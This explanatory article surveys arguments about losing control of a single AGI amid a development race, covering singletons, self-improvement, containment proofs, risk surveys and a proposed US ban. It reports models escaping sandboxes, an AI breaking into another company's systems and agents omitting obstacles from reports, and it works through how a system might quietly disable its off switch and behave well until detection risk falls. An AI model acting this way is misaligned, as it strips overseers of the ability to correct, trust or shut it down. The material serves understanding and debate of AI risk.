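# A single artificial general intelligence: the risk of losing control in a race to build it

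## What a single general system is, and what losing control of it means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly any cognitive task that people can do. Some researchers believe that if a company or government built one such system and then made it more capable, nobody could contain it. They also believe that competition to build it first makes this outcome more likely. Others reject all or part of this argument. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about words, because "single" and "control" can each mean several things.

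### General, superhuman and all-knowing

AGI differs from other AI in its breadth. An AGI could keep a small firm's accounts, draft its lease and repair its website, all to the standard of a competent professional, without engineers rebuilding it for each job. A chess program that beats every living player is not an AGI, because it cannot do other kinds of work, such as drafting a lease.

Whether such a system already exists depends on how strictly one reads "nearly any". In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that its model GPT-6 Astra marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). But Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that present systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities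 of humans. The argument about control doesn't depend on when such a system arrives, because it concerns what happens afterward.

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who works on AI, gave CBS News an example: "some AI or massive cluster of AIs" that together are smarter than all eight billion people. His wording leaves open whether superintelligence would be one system or many.

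No such system could literally be all-knowing, though people sometimes call it that. A machine learns from records and sensors, and most facts never reach either, such as what a minister will decide tomorrow or what lies under a field that nobody has drilled. Some mathematical questions have no computable answer. Among current models, Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released in November 2026, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so its training covers nothing from the last months before its release. More capable models also don't always make fewer errors. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index of general ability in October 2026, but Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026) reported that Carbon gave false answers on a test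 of factual knowledge at a higher rate than Argon, the Google model before it.

The argument about control requires a system to have broad ability and a large advantage over the people and rival systems that stand in its way, but it does not require omniscience. A grandmaster plays imperfect chess and still beats a beginner every time. Computer security is a starker case, since an intruder needs only one exploitable flaw. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for security work, on 1,829 software flaws that were already public, and the model found 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It missed about 190, but that would not protect a network that had one of the other 1,639.

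### Three meanings of "single"

A single general system, in the sense used here, is one model, together with its running copies, that has general ability by itself. A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training fixes, and a company can run many copies of it at once. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are two products with different safeguards, but they count as one model because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Running more copies doesn't change the count. Anthropic set 1,000 Fable agents (an agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and taking actions) to rewrite an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. The job took them 30 hours, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. All 1,000 agents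 ran on one model, so they would all share any flaw in it.

The word "single" can also refer to one developer rather than one system. By late November 2026, Google alone offered four Gemini 4 models. One company could lead the field with a dozen systems. If it published a system's weights, or a thief copied them, many other companies could run that system.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), this agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A superintelligent machine could hold that position, as could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic.

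A singleton could even be a set of norms. Bostrom imagines a moral code under which followers give preferential treatment to other followers. Once enough people adopt the code and can detect those who cheat, joining benefits everyone still outside it, and the code spreads until it governs the whole society without needing a ruler. Bostrom (1998) had already written, in an email about the concept, that a singleton does not imply "a unity of mind" and could contain many independent minds.

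These meanings don't always apply together. Two rival states might each own a single general system, and then there would be no singleton. A world republic could be a singleton without any AI. Building the best model would lead to rule by one power only if it brought a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. If the developer can still command the system, the developer holds that lead and becomes the new power. Otherwise, the system does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has the first outcome in mind when he warns of "the most intense concentration of power in human history", in a post that CBS News quotes.

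Bostrom does not treat a singleton as bad in itself, since it could end arms races, which independent powers struggle to do by agreement. He worries that if a singleton goes wrong, there will be no other states to overtake it, take in its emigrants or set it an example, as there are when one state among many goes wrong. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but he calls the question open. Much of his support is the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. That trend does not show when a singleton would form, or whether it is more likely to be a machine than a government.

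### Alignment, containment and loss of control

Alignment means making a system's goals and behavior match what its developers or users intend. In a small failure of alignment, an agent asked to finish a piece of software might meet a problem it cannot solve and fail to mention it in its final report. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles in this way. It reported this in the models' system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. The blogger thezvi quotes the card at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

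Containment means keeping a system from affecting the world except through channels its operators allow. The usual tool is a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Anthropic built a deliberately weak one and ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

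That is a large improvement in how the models behave, but not in how well the sandbox contains them. Even a weak sandbox will hold a model that doesn't try to escape, so the result doesn't show whether a strong one would hold a more capable model that kept trying. The models' behaviour is also hard to interpret, because Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

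Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. A single escape is not loss of control. CBS News reported that in 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Containment failed, but OpenAI could still stop the model. People would lose control if, for example, a model copied itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries, so that deleting any one copy would leave the others running.

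Loss of control is also different from extinction, though people often discuss the two together. Tegmark put the chance of losing control within a few decades at "way above 50%" if an unfettered race continues. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of a worse event, AI killing all humans within a decade, at more than 10%. Both numbers are personal judgments, and it would be a mistake to compare them as if they measured the same risk.

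In the server example, people lose control suddenly, within days or weeks, and could later identify the moment it happened. Control can also be lost gradually. Suppose a bank lets a model propose loans and keeps staff to check them. The checks rarely change anything, so the bank drops most of them. The people who knew how to judge a loan retire, and the regulator, unable to keep up with the volume, starts using its own model. Each step is sensible, and somebody could reverse it at the time. Twenty years later, the off switch still works, but nobody uses it because that would halt lending across the country.

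Whether the bank's country has lost control depends on how one reads "can no longer". The change involved no escape, hostile aim or single system, and a sandbox test would not have detected it. Pressure for this kind of change may be strong even if alignment succeeds. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that many people who oppose handing the future to AI have still come to expect "very strong forces" pushing towards a handover once a superintelligence exists.

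### Self-improvement and takeoff

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team, set out the original form of the argument in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good's most quoted passage, reproduced by the e-book library Bookmate, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition,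 which Good gave half a sentence, has since become the main point of dispute.

The modern name for Good's loop is recursive self-improvement (RSI): AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. People disagree about where this leads, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the first generation takes twelve months to build its successor, and every generation works twice as fast as the last. The steps then take twelve months, six, three and so on, and the total never reaches twenty-four months, however many steps there are. But if each successor is also twice as hard to design, every step takes twelve months and progress is steady rather than explosive. If the difficulty grows any faster, progress slows down. "Full" RSI would need no human involvement, but developers already treat partial RSI as a risk. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has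 released that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement on the company's own risk scale. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5.2's and Mythos 5.2's gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) connected Good's machine to the singleton by arguing that a superintelligence could itself become the one power with no rival. Whether it would depends heavily on the takeoff's speed, which could be anything from days to decades, and on whether progress is smooth or abrupt. A six-month takeoff would be fast but smooth if a slightly better system appeared every week, while a thirty-year one might contain a long stall and then a leap. A slower takeoff gives people more time to respond, and a smoother one lets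 them practise on systems only a little weaker than the dangerous one. The date when superintelligence arrives is a separate question. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, estimates that it could emerge within one to ten years, and one could accept that estimate while expecting either kind of takeoff.

### The systems of December 2026

A handful of companies now sell general models, and they replace them every few months. In November 2026, according to TecAdmin, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the 9th, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and Neon on the 18th, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on the 16th, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on the 17th. Customers use the same models for very different work. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that staff in engineering, research,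 sales and administration all sent requests to its large reasoning models, though technical staff did so more often. These models increasingly work as many agents at once. Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system, according to Business Today, and Google has previewed a feature that turns one prompt into "a coordinated team of agents" (International Business Times Australia, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet*). Anthropic says that often only a few months separate the leading American developers, according to Dima (2026) in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*.

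### Four positions and three questions

Some researchers hold that a single superhuman system would defeat any attempt to contain it, and that a race makes it more likely that someone will build one before anyone knows how to control it. Others expect development to be gradual, with faults appearing in weaker systems while people can still correct them. Others expect general ability to come from many narrower agents working together (a "patchwork AGI"), in which case people would need to govern a network rather than one machine. Still others accept much of the danger but argue that careful developers should stay in the race and slow it, because leaving would give less careful developers the lead.

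They disagree about whether anyone could gain an overwhelming lead or rivals will always be a few months behind, whether people can keep control of systems more capable than themselves, and how a race affects the competitors' caution.

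## The case that a single superhuman system could not be contained

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known version of this case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has argued for a stronger one for years, and two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote it up for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of a book-length essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, gives a third version, with more about the race. The three differ in detail but rely on roughly the same five premises:

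1. An AI system that is good at AI research improves itself, or builds better successors, until it far outperforms people.
2. That system gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Nearly any goal gives it a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources.
4. Training does not reliably give a system the goal its developers intend.
5. Nobody can undo the first failure.

Anyone who accepts all five should expect the builders of such a system to lose control of it for good.

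### How the premises work

The premise about self-improvement is Good's loop. Bostrom expresses its speed as "optimization power" (the skill and effort that go into improving the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the next improvement is). Once the system supplies most of the effort, each gain in ability raises optimization power, but nobody knows how fast recalcitrance would rise. Aguirre argues that nothing about the human level would halt the process, since current models already read a book in seconds and work in dozens of languages, but he doesn't call a runaway inevitable.

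A system far ahead of everyone else might turn its lead into power through weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion or money. People who argue that such a system could not be contained disagree most about this premise. Aguirre scorns the idea that a company or government could use an obedient AGI to stop its rivals. He expects the military and cyber routes to end in war, and he dismisses persuasion as "magical thinking". He finds it more plausible that the AI itself would prevail.

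The claim that nearly any goal leads to resistance is known as instrumental convergence. Systems with very different final goals would adopt the same intermediate ones, because those help with almost anything. Bostrom's list includes staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. The argument doesn't assume malice or a survival instinct. Suppose a system is assigned to cut a shipping company's fuel bill and picks whichever plan is most likely to succeed. It has a 90% chance of succeeding if it keeps running and no chance if its operators shut it down, and there is a 20% chance that they will. Its overall chance is therefore 72%. Disabling the off switch without anyone noticing would raise that to 90%. The same calculation would apply to a system trying to cure malaria.

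The same arithmetic shows how tests could mislead. Suppose the operators catch tampering 30% of the time and then always shut the system down. Tampering now gives a 63% chance of success, which is worse than 72%, so the system leaves the switch alone. Once it is skilled enough to push the risk of detection below 20%, tampering gives it the better chance. The engineers would see good behavior until that change, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn".

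This argument assumes a system that plans toward a distant result and gives no weight to obeying its operators. A program that translates a page and then stops has almost nothing to gain from staying on. Developers could also try to build a system whose goal includes accepting shutdown, but they would need a way to instill that goal.

Engineers train a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well, rather than by writing goals into it. The score depends only on what the model does, so two models could do equally well in training, one because it has the intended goal and the other because it has a different goal that happens to produce good scores in the same situations. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, but people came to like sex and sweet food, and when they had the means they invented contraception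 and artificial sweeteners. Aguirre draws a comparison with a psychopath who knows what others consider right and can act accordingly when it suits him.

Aguirre sees two ways to make an AGI safe, complete obedience or real concern for people, and he argues that nobody knows how to produce either. He counts a chatbot's refusal to explain how to mix a poison as an early sign of lost control, but this is a weak example because the developer chose that behavior and could change it. He is more persuasive on the developers' plan to have each generation of AI align the next. He compares it to a fern that gets a first grader to look after it. The first grader leaves instructions for a second grader, who does the same for a third grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each handover may look fine, but the company will look after the fern only as far as its managers already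 care about ferns. The analogy assumes that nobody along the way can check whether a handover worked.

The last premise is that developers could not learn from a failure, as engineers in most fields do. Yudkowsky and Soares liken the problem to launching a space probe, which no one can bring back for repair. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and must then rely on those methods with a system strong enough to do so. If the methods fail then, the system has the means and a reason to prevent a second attempt. Researchers who expect gradual progress reply that the last weak system and the first strong one will be nearly alike. Aguirre allows that a rogue system might do little harm if people could still shut it down, so the failure becomes permanent only when the system can also deceive its operators, copy itself elsewhere or gather power.

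Aguirre locates the danger in AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may beat every human expert, but it does one job and takes no actions of its own. A self-driving car acts by itself, but it only drives. A system with all three properties could notice that it needs more computing power, work out how to get it, and then get it.

### A proof about perfect checkers

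Bostrom sorted the possible defenses into two classes. "Capability control" limits what a system can do, for example by boxing it in, running it on poor hardware or setting tripwires that shut it down. "Motivation selection" tries to shape its goals. A completely isolated system is of no use to anyone, but one that talks to its operators might persuade them to release it. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in text chats and convinced some of his partners to let him out. He never published the conversations, so the experiment is weak evidence.

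Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) looked for a more rigorous result in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They assume, for the sake of argument, a perfect box in which experts can study a superintelligence before deciding whether to let it out. They then prove that the experts could not have a method that always tells them correctly whether the system would do harm.

1. Suppose that someone has written a perfect checker, Harm(R, D). For every program R and every input D, it finishes in a finite time and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people.
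2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), which has two instructions. It runs T on I in isolation, where T can't affect anyone, and then it runs a routine that harms people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T finishes. If T runs forever, nobody gets hurt.
4. So anyone who applied Harm to HaltHarm would learn whether T ever finishes. As T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the "halting problem", which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.
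5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem. Therefore no perfect Harm exists.

T could, for example, go through the even numbers from 4 upward and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. In 1742 Christian Goldbach raised the question of whether such a number exists, and mathematicians failed to answer it for centuries. Harm would have to answer it just to check a program of two instructions.

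Turing proved his own result by contradiction. If a perfect halting-checker existed, one could use it to write a program that reads the text of any program, checks whether that program would halt when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given *its* own text, this new program would halt if and only if it did not halt.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this argument to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on an input as complex as the state of the world. A guarantee about the machine would then have to cover every program it might run.

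The proof is sound, but its scope is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Even Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody can contain powerful AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs". *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, develops the same point. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, engineers can sometimes prove things about a particular program they designed with proof in mind, as they have for an operating system.

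A puzzle in the paper has since illustrated this. The "busy beaver" problem asks which simple machine of a given size writes the most symbols before it halts. No single method can answer it for every size. The answer for five-state machines was still unknown in 2021, but in 2024 a group of mostly amateur mathematicians proved it by working through the machines and finding arguments for the hard ones.

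Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply about particular designs, arguing that formal proofs work only for restricted programs, such as train schedulers, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. CSER doubts this, because useful problems are not arbitrary and engineers could build a system that does not run arbitrary code. CSER is right about the logic, but nobody has a formal proof of this kind for a large neural network, or even a mathematical definition of "harm" to use in one. CSER also accepts that complex systems may be unpredictable in practice.

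The theorem also allows for a checker whose only mistakes are refusals of harmless programs. It would approve a program only when it could prove the program harmless and refuse everything else, including many harmless programs, so it would never let a harmful one through. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in the best case people would face a small but positive error rate, but the proof allows all of those errors to be false alarms. This caution would make the checker less useful. If it refused every powerful system, it would protect people only if they obeyed it.

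A more basic reason not to rest much on the theorem is that it has nothing to do with intelligence. It applies equally to the apps on a phone, and Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without any formal guarantee that one of them won't start a nuclear war. The case that superintelligence is more dangerous than a phone therefore has to rest on the other premises. Manuel Alfonseca was modest about the result, telling Yuan (2021) that if AGI never arrives the theorem will be "just a theoretical exercise".

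Aguirre draws on a different result, Ashby's law of requisite variety, from the study of control systems. Roughly, a controller needs as many settings as the thing it controls has ways to vary. He asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster, and concludes that people could no more control a superintelligence than a fern could control General Motors. He writes that this "approaches a mathematical fact", but concedes in a footnote that the formal results are less thorough than those in pure mathematics, and that a system built by quite different methods might have provable safety properties. The law rules out detailed control but not a veto, because an off switch needs only two settings. The switch could fail, though, if the system had both a reason and the ability to disable it.

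### One system or many, and what the race adds

Of the five premises, only the one about a decisive strategic advantage requires a single system. Several companies could each have a system that improves itself. Instrumental convergence and the unreliability of training apply to each of a hundred systems as much as to one. If the companies trained their models in similar ways, every model might have the same fault.

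The premise about irreversible failure does change when there are many systems. People couldn't recover from the first failure of a single dominant system, but with many, the others might stop one that went wrong, and people might recover. They could still lose control gradually, though. Aguirre describes a chief executive whose competitors all use AGI advisers. She can't follow how hers reaches its conclusions, but the advice keeps turning out well, and eventually her job consists of clicking "yes, go ahead". David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with large-scale AI risks, describes the same process in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), saying that "we are handing over more and more power" to AI as it automates the economy.

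Aguirre thinks a single system would be safer in one respect. If only a few parties had AGI and felt no pressure to race one another, they could choose to hold it at roughly the human level. Once AGI was widespread and autonomous, he thinks it would be almost impossible to stop one system or another from making itself more powerful.

The race is not a premise of this argument, and the people who make the argument disagree about how much the race matters. Yudkowsky and Soares think that anyone who builds superhuman AI with present methods will fail, however careful they are, so the race mainly reduces the time in which people might find better methods. Aguirre thinks the race decides the outcome. He describes a way for AGI to go well, in which people build it slowly and under control, with the agreement of many parties, and keep it from becoming superintelligent, but he thinks competition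 has ruled this out for now.

Competition takes away time for testing. If a company needs six months to examine a new model for hidden goals and its nearest rival is three months behind, the company will come second if it finishes the tests. Competition also makes it harder to stop. A company that halts over a worrying but inconclusive test result gives up its revenue and its lead to a rival who may see the same warning and ignore it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, wrote that his colleagues understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

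Aguirre thinks a race between companies or states can end in only four ways. The racers might stop by agreement or under outside force. One might win and prevent the rest from continuing. They might destroy one another's ability to continue. Or several might reach superintelligence at about the same time. He argues that a government that saw a rival about to win would have strong reason to sabotage or attack it, so trying to win would probably lead to war. If several reached superintelligence together, the AI systems would end up in charge, or hostile powers would each hold a terrible weapon. That leaves an agreement to stop. But Aguirre is only predicting that a motive for war would lead to war, and his own precedent points to another possibility. Late in the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union concluded that nobody could win a nuclear war, and they agreed to cut their arsenals.

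### How many researchers share the fear

When Coxon resigned, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (International Business Times). Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the chance at more than 10%, agreed: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop a standard method of training models on human feedback, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

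These people spoke up because they were worried, so surveys are a better guide to how common the worry is. The research group AI Impacts polled people who publish at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 survey reached 2,778 of them and asked some for the probability of future progress in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Even so, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the full report on the 2023 survey, found that 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists put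 at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome.

The concern may have grown since then. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (Hanania) reproduces results from a December 2024 survey, whose date fits the fourth AI Impacts round. A quarter of the researchers put extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. The median is twice the 2023 figure, but that is a real rise only if the wording of the question stayed the same. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a different survey favored slowing or stopping work on frontier models.

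Small changes in a question can change the estimates considerably. In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10%, although the second event is only one way for the first to happen. The choice of respondents matters even more. When organizers put an adapted version of the 2023 question to the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the average answer before the event was 50.5%.

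Well-known individuals' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of thousands. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects figures that run from below 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9% for Yampolskiy, with Yudkowsky above 95%. They differ partly because some refer to extinction and others to permanent disempowerment, and partly because modest disagreements about each of the argument's five premises compound into much larger ones about its conclusion. Someone who gave each premise a 95% chance, assuming that the ones before it held, would put the conclusion at about 77%. At 80% for each premise the conclusion comes to 33%, and at 50% it comes to 3%.

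Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that figures like these are not science. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says that scientific claims must be falsifiable, "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". No observation made in 2026 could refute a 10% chance of extinction by 2036, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to check the forecast. Her objection to the numbers is hard to answer, but it is weaker against the premises, since researchers can test whether training installs the intended goals and measure how quickly AI speeds up AI research.

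Critics also complain that the story skips the practical steps. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that building a pathogen is like building with Legos without instructions, because if the temperature or the order of assembly is wrong "the whole thing collapses". Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that a much smarter AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus, and Soares suggested that it might use an automated laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares reply more generally that a person can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without being able to predict its moves. People know this about chess from a huge number of recorded games, but there is no such record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence.

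### Calls for a halt or a ban

Soares considers the death of everyone on Earth "the most likely outcome" if development continues. People who hold that view have little interest in safer ways to continue, because if training is unreliable and the first failure can't be undone, better testing only postpones the disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that stops anyone from building superintelligence and requires monitoring of large stocks of AI chips. In a 2023 essay in *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data center that broke such limits. Aguirre's narrower proposal would cap the computing power that goes into AI but still allow powerful tools that lack the full combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre helped found, runs a petition to halt the development of superintelligence,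 and Hinton has signed it.

In the United States, this position has reached Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the House version the next day. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The bill counts a system as advanced if its training used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that GPT-4 probably crossed in 2023, so the pause would cover every frontier model. During the pause, companies could not train or fine-tune these systems or deploy unreleased ones. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face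 up to 20 years in prison.

A ban needs a definition, and the sponsors have changed theirs. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in early September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would outlaw AGI, and perhaps some models already on sale. According to The Standard, the House bill covers AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Even with this narrower wording, regulators would have to decide when a series of ordinary improvements becomes illegal, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out.

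Some employees of the leading companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said the most likely result of the current path is an "existential catastrophe for humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). In announcing the bill, its sponsors pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all promised to stop if their technology outran their safeguards, and accused them of doing nothing meaningful to honor those promises (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

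The objection that matters most to the bill's prospects is that other countries might keep developing AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, according to Common Dreams. In response, the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls. If those failed, the ban would stop American companies while foreign developers continued. But if the five premises are true, a foreign superintelligence would be no easier for its makers to control than an American one, so those who accept the premises think China has as much reason as the United States to want a treaty. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders intends to reintroduce it when the new Congress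 meets in January 2027.

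## The case that development will be gradual and controllable

Engineers in most fields get many chances to learn from serious failures. When steam boilers exploded and airliners crashed, investigators learned enough from the wreckage to make later ones safer. Some researchers expect AI to develop in the same way, with faults appearing in systems too weak to do lasting damage and people fixing them as they go. If they are right, this weakens the argument that nobody could contain a superhuman system, which depends on people getting no second chance after the first serious failure.

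### Continuous, slow and correctable

People who expect development to be gradual and controllable usually claim that AI capability will grow without large jumps, that its effects will spread slowly through the economy, and that people can correct problems as they appear. Only the last claim rules out a loss of control, and it doesn't follow from the other two.

A fault can be fixed in time only if someone notices it in a weak system, the same fault would matter in a strong one, and the fix is ready before the strong system is running. Smooth growth guarantees none of these conditions. Suppose a measure of ability doubles steadily every four months, and a legislature needs two years to turn an alarming incident into a law. By then the measure has doubled six times, and the law applies to systems that score 64 times as high as the ones that prompted it.

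Slow spread doesn't guarantee that problems will be corrected either. Coal and oil took more than a century to transform the world economy, and scientists warned about the climate for decades, yet emissions kept rising because stopping was expensive. Spread is also slow when customers have to buy a product, install it and retrain their staff, but a thief who copies a model's weights can skip those steps.

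People might keep control even if progress were abrupt. If a model became superhuman at mathematics overnight but ran on a single computer with no network connection, its operators could still switch it off.

### Christiano's argument for continuous takeoff

Paul Christiano, who was warning of an irreversible loss of control by 2026, is also the best-known defender of continuous progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents him as the heir to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued for gradual progress a decade earlier. The reasoning of Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, runs roughly as follows:

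1. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the real one.
2. The slightly worse version would still be enormously useful. People would put it to work, and it would bring economic growth and military power almost as great as the real one would.
3. So the world will already have changed radically by the time the most capable system arrives.

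Christiano calls this a "slow takeoff", but it is slow only compared with a sudden leap. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At its usual growth of about 3% a year, the world economy takes 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and he forecasts even faster growth after that. A slow takeoff also means that AI disrupts the world sooner, because systems almost as good as the best one have their effects before it exists.

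Tom Davidson, who modeled takeoff by estimating how much computing power AI would need to do human jobs, reached a similar conclusion. He predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this with Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but dangerous to ski down.

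Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the argument in writing in 2021. Yudkowsky expects an abrupt takeoff, and he has long used the atomic pile to show how a gradual change can have an abrupt effect. The reaction in a pile dies out when each fission triggers slightly less than one more on average, but adding a little uranium can raise that average just above one, and the reaction then grows exponentially. AI research could have a similar threshold, at the point where systems improve their successors faster than the work gets harder.

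Christiano's argument is strongest while many companies are close to the frontier and can sell each small improvement. It is weaker if a company keeps its best system to itself and uses it to speed up its own research. A slightly worse version would still exist, as his first step requires, but it wouldn't reach the economy, and outsiders would get little warning. His argument is also about how the danger would arrive, not whether people could handle it. Systems that improve gradually can still become too advanced for anyone to check what they are doing.

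### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, make the fullest case that people can stay in control. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. A "normal" technology in their sense can still transform the economy, and they expect AI to do so over decades. They think people can and should keep it as a tool.

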